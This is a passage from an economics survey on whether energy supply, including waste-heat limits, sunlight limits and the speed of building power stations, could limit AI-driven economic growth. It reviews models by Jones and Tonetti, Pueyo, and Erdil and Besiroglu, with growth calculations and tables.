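*GATE* assumes that power is available for every chip someone buys, so its growth rates aren't evidence that energy won't be a bottleneck. The paper lists electricity supply among the constraints to add in future versions and says that including such constraints could substantially change the timing of AI deployment. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing. Including that effect would often make growth so fast that the model would need limits on energy, heat and raw materials to remain solvable.

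### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The most prominent recent case for slow growth is about human labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. This makes every task essential, so output can't exceed what the scarcest one allows, even if machines do unlimited amounts of all the others. The paper calls the scarce tasks weak links.

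Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain American growth since 1950. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at the tasks each performed. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks were automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

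Then they simulate the future under two assumptions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the faster case at 13% a year by 2040, but the blog's author expects automation to come sooner, raising growth to at least 30% by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

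Energy isn't one of the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, so its machines keep improving even if the energy supply doesn't grow. This matters little in the slow case, since the energy supply could easily grow 2.5% a year, but it matters a great deal in the fast case. Infinite income is impossible with a finite energy supply, so energy would be a likely candidate for the next bottleneck as AI removed the last human ones. The model's 2060 date is best read as the point by which something outside the model would have become the limit on growth.

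A shortage of power could also slow AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which better AI systems discover better algorithms. AI companies use much of their compute for experiments, and AI researchers would also need compute to run. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, a million AI researchers with too few chips for experiments would achieve little. Energy would then limit the discovery of new methods as well as their use, making it less likely that better software could make up for scarce power.

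### Models that start from energy

Nachtrieb and Smith model the energy sector in the detail that the economists leave out. Their simulation tracks fuel stocks, the capacity to extract each fuel and the construction of new energy sources. But it has no production function, and energy demand grows at preset rates. In the simulation, a shortage can leave demand unmet, but it can't raise prices, discourage AI companies or encourage them to design better chips.

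Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, treat energy as central to the economy. Pueyo includes natural resources and the state of the environment in his production function, alongside labour and capital. He argues that very advanced technology would turn every shortage of materials into a shortage of energy. For example, machines could recover metals scattered through waste or common rock, but only by using a lot of energy. If he is right, energy would become harder to replace as technology improved, because replacing anything else would require energy.

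He also doubts that efficiency would reduce total energy use, because firms competing to grow would spend their savings on more production (a rebound effect). But he thinks output measured in money could keep rising without more energy. He argues that scarce resources might limit the number of intelligent machines without stopping each one from becoming more capable. He compares this to ecosystems that have reached their limits, where the production of living matter stagnates or declines but species that process more information often replace simpler ones. Pueyo's argument is a thought experiment without estimated growth rates, so it doesn't show how much these constraints might slow growth.

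### How much energy AI's output needs

The amount of energy used per dollar of output is easier to measure. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that output per unit of energy rises if AI's energy use grows more slowly than the output it creates, and falls if it grows faster. The paper describes one future in which AI first increases energy use along with growth, as the first industrial revolution did, and another in which people delay adopting AI until its energy costs are manageable.

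AI services in 2025 used about as much energy per dollar as the rest of the economy. The world uses roughly 1.5 kWh of primary energy for each dollar of output. OpenAI's revenue of $1.20 per kWh of electricity works out to about 1.9 kWh of primary energy per dollar, or somewhat less if its data centers ran below full capacity. Revenue leaves out the value customers get from AI beyond what they pay, so AI may already be producing more value per unit of energy than the economy does on average.

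A system that did $30 of work an hour on 1 kilowatt would need about 0.08 kWh of primary energy per dollar, a twentieth of the world average. Early AI labour could therefore raise output substantially with little extra energy. This advantage would shrink as AI labour became plentiful and its price fell. The system's work might also require factories and vehicles that use far more energy than its chips.

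### Years of 30% growth before each ceiling

At 30% growth a year from today's 19 TW, energy use would reach the waste-heat limit of 1.6e15 watts in about 17 years and all intercepted sunlight in about 35. Rising efficiency would delay both dates. If output grows 30% a year and output per unit of energy rises by a fraction e each year, then

years = ln(limit ÷ 19 TW) ÷ [ln(1.3) − ln(1 + e)]

| Yearly rise in output per unit of energy | Years to the heat limit | Years to all intercepted sunlight | Growth in output by the heat limit |
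|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 35 | 84-fold |
| 1.2%, as in 1965–2020 | 18 | 36 | 100-fold |
| 5% | 21 | 43 | 230-fold |
| 10% | 27 | 54 | 1,060-fold |
| 20% | 55 | 114 | 2 million-fold |

Efficiency gains at the historical rate would delay the heat limit by only about a year. Rates of 10% and 20% would delay it much longer, but only if efficiency kept improving that fast for decades. In the last row, each unit of energy would have to produce about 24,000 times as much output as it does today. That might be possible for online services, but not for smelting metal or lifting bricks.

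If efficiency can improve only by a fixed factor, the improvement delays reaching any ceiling by the same number of years. A tenfold improvement adds about nine years of 30% growth. The 200-fold gain that may be possible for CMOS chips would add 20 years, but only if the whole economy used its energy for computing.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it used all the sunlight reaching Earth. Their figure for sunlight is about a quarter of the correct one, probably because they divided by four twice when averaging over the globe, and their figure for present energy use is about double the correct one. The correct ratio is about 9,000, which adds eight years of growth at 30% a year. However, they allow for only 100-fold growth overall because they think land would run short sooner. They conclude that this still permits explosive growth if the transition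 to full automation takes 20 years or less. A 100-fold rise over exactly 20 years averages 26% a year, so growth could pass 30% in some years only if it were uneven.

### A lasting brake or a cost of investment

People who expect energy to hold AI back mostly agree with those who don't about the ceilings, but they disagree about how much energy will limit growth before those ceilings are reached. Pueyo expects faster growth to quickly use up any new room for expansion, while Erdil and Besiroglu think investment can relieve a shortage. A 70-fold rise in the price of energy would make power stations extremely profitable to build.

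Investment also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, whose economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. They argue that explosive growth needs only twice that best rate, and that AI would help reach it. China's growth is encouraging evidence that factories and power lines can be built quickly, but China was one country copying existing technology, and doubling its best rate across the whole world would be a big step.

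To see how much the speed of construction matters, suppose AI lets every input except energy grow 50% a year, and energy starts at 5% of cost. The table gives the number of years in which output grows by at least 30%, ignoring the ceilings.

| Growth in energy supply | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3 years | 17 years |
| 19% a year | 6 years | 34 years |

The 5% is the growth in electricity supply that the power plants built in 2025 would allow, and the 19% is Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could initially expand electricity generation. In every case, output growth eventually falls towards the growth rate of the energy supply. With 5% energy growth and an elasticity of 0.3, output growth drops from 46% in the first year to 8% in the seventh, when output is only five times today's.

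Energy could end an economic explosion very early if power stations were built only as fast as they are now and little could replace their output. But Binder expects the second doubling of electricity generation to take only two years, which is growth of 41% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would still be growing about 41% a year when the first doubling ended, so growth in the electricity supply would speed up before the shortage could pull output growth below 30%. Energy would then be expensive but would not hold back the expansion until the economy approached the heat limit. Binder's estimate depends, however, on robots being able to build power stations and on governments allowing them to.
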